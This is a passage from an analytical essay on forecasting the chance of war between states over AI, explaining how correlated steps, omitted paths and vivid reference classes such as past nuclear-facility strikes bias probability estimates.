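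An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm or alarming, and each of four steps has a 10% chance in a calm world and a 50% chance in an alarming one. The average for each step is 30%, and multiplying four of these gives 0.8%. But the chance of all four steps happening is 0.01% in the calm world and 6.25% in the alarming one. The true chance is the average of those two, about 3.1%, which is almost four times as high and comes nearly all from the alarming world.

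The steps towards a strike are probably positively correlated. One of the four variables in the RAND study is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Leaders who think so are more likely to believe alarming intelligence, to see a strike as useful and to accept the risk. Delaney describes the three premises behind his 25% estimate for the MAIM thesis as "largely independent", but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate strongly.

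A chain also leaves out any path that skips a step. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of a state that considers firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system there. There is a 70% chance that no country will be close to a decisive lead by 2030. If, in that case, there is a 10% chance that a rival wrongly believes one is, the same later steps add 0.3 percentage points to the estimate.

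The country in the lead might also attack. Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The four-step chain covers only attacks to prevent a monopoly. If attacks to preserve one were equally likely, including them would double the US–China estimate for 2030. Including this path and false alarms raises the total for all routes from 4% to 5% by 2030, and from 11% to 13% by 2035.

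Adding more paths causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. People are reluctant to assign any path a probability below 1%, so a forecaster who imagines ten separate ways for a war over AI to start may end up near 10% without evidence for any of them.

### Choosing a vivid reference class

Estimates come out too high when people choose the cases that come to mind most easily. Since the 2026 war, those include attacks on data centres. A rate of two wars with such attacks in five years implies a 71% chance of another by 2030. That may be a reasonable forecast for attacks on data centres in general, but it is a very poor one for attacks meant to slow AI progress, since no attacker in those wars is known to have had that aim.

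The campaigns against Iran have a similar effect on the nuclear record. Counting peacetime attacks from 2001 onward gives an estimate of 30% by 2030, compared with 13% when counting from 1941. A growing willingness among governments to attack could justify using the shorter period, but starting in 2001 needs a reason other than that most of the attacks came later.

Cases in which nothing happened are easy to forget, but they belong in the denominator of any rate meant to cover all hostile neighbours. Fuhrmann notes that Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel, yet Israel did not bomb Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. Zambia may have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s, but it was far too weak to destroy the programme.

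A forecaster can guard against this by writing down the rules for including a case before looking up which cases ended in an attack. The rules might require that two states were hostile, and that one feared the other's programme and had the means to reach it. Choosing the rules still takes judgement, but writing them first makes it harder to tailor them to Osirak and Natanz.
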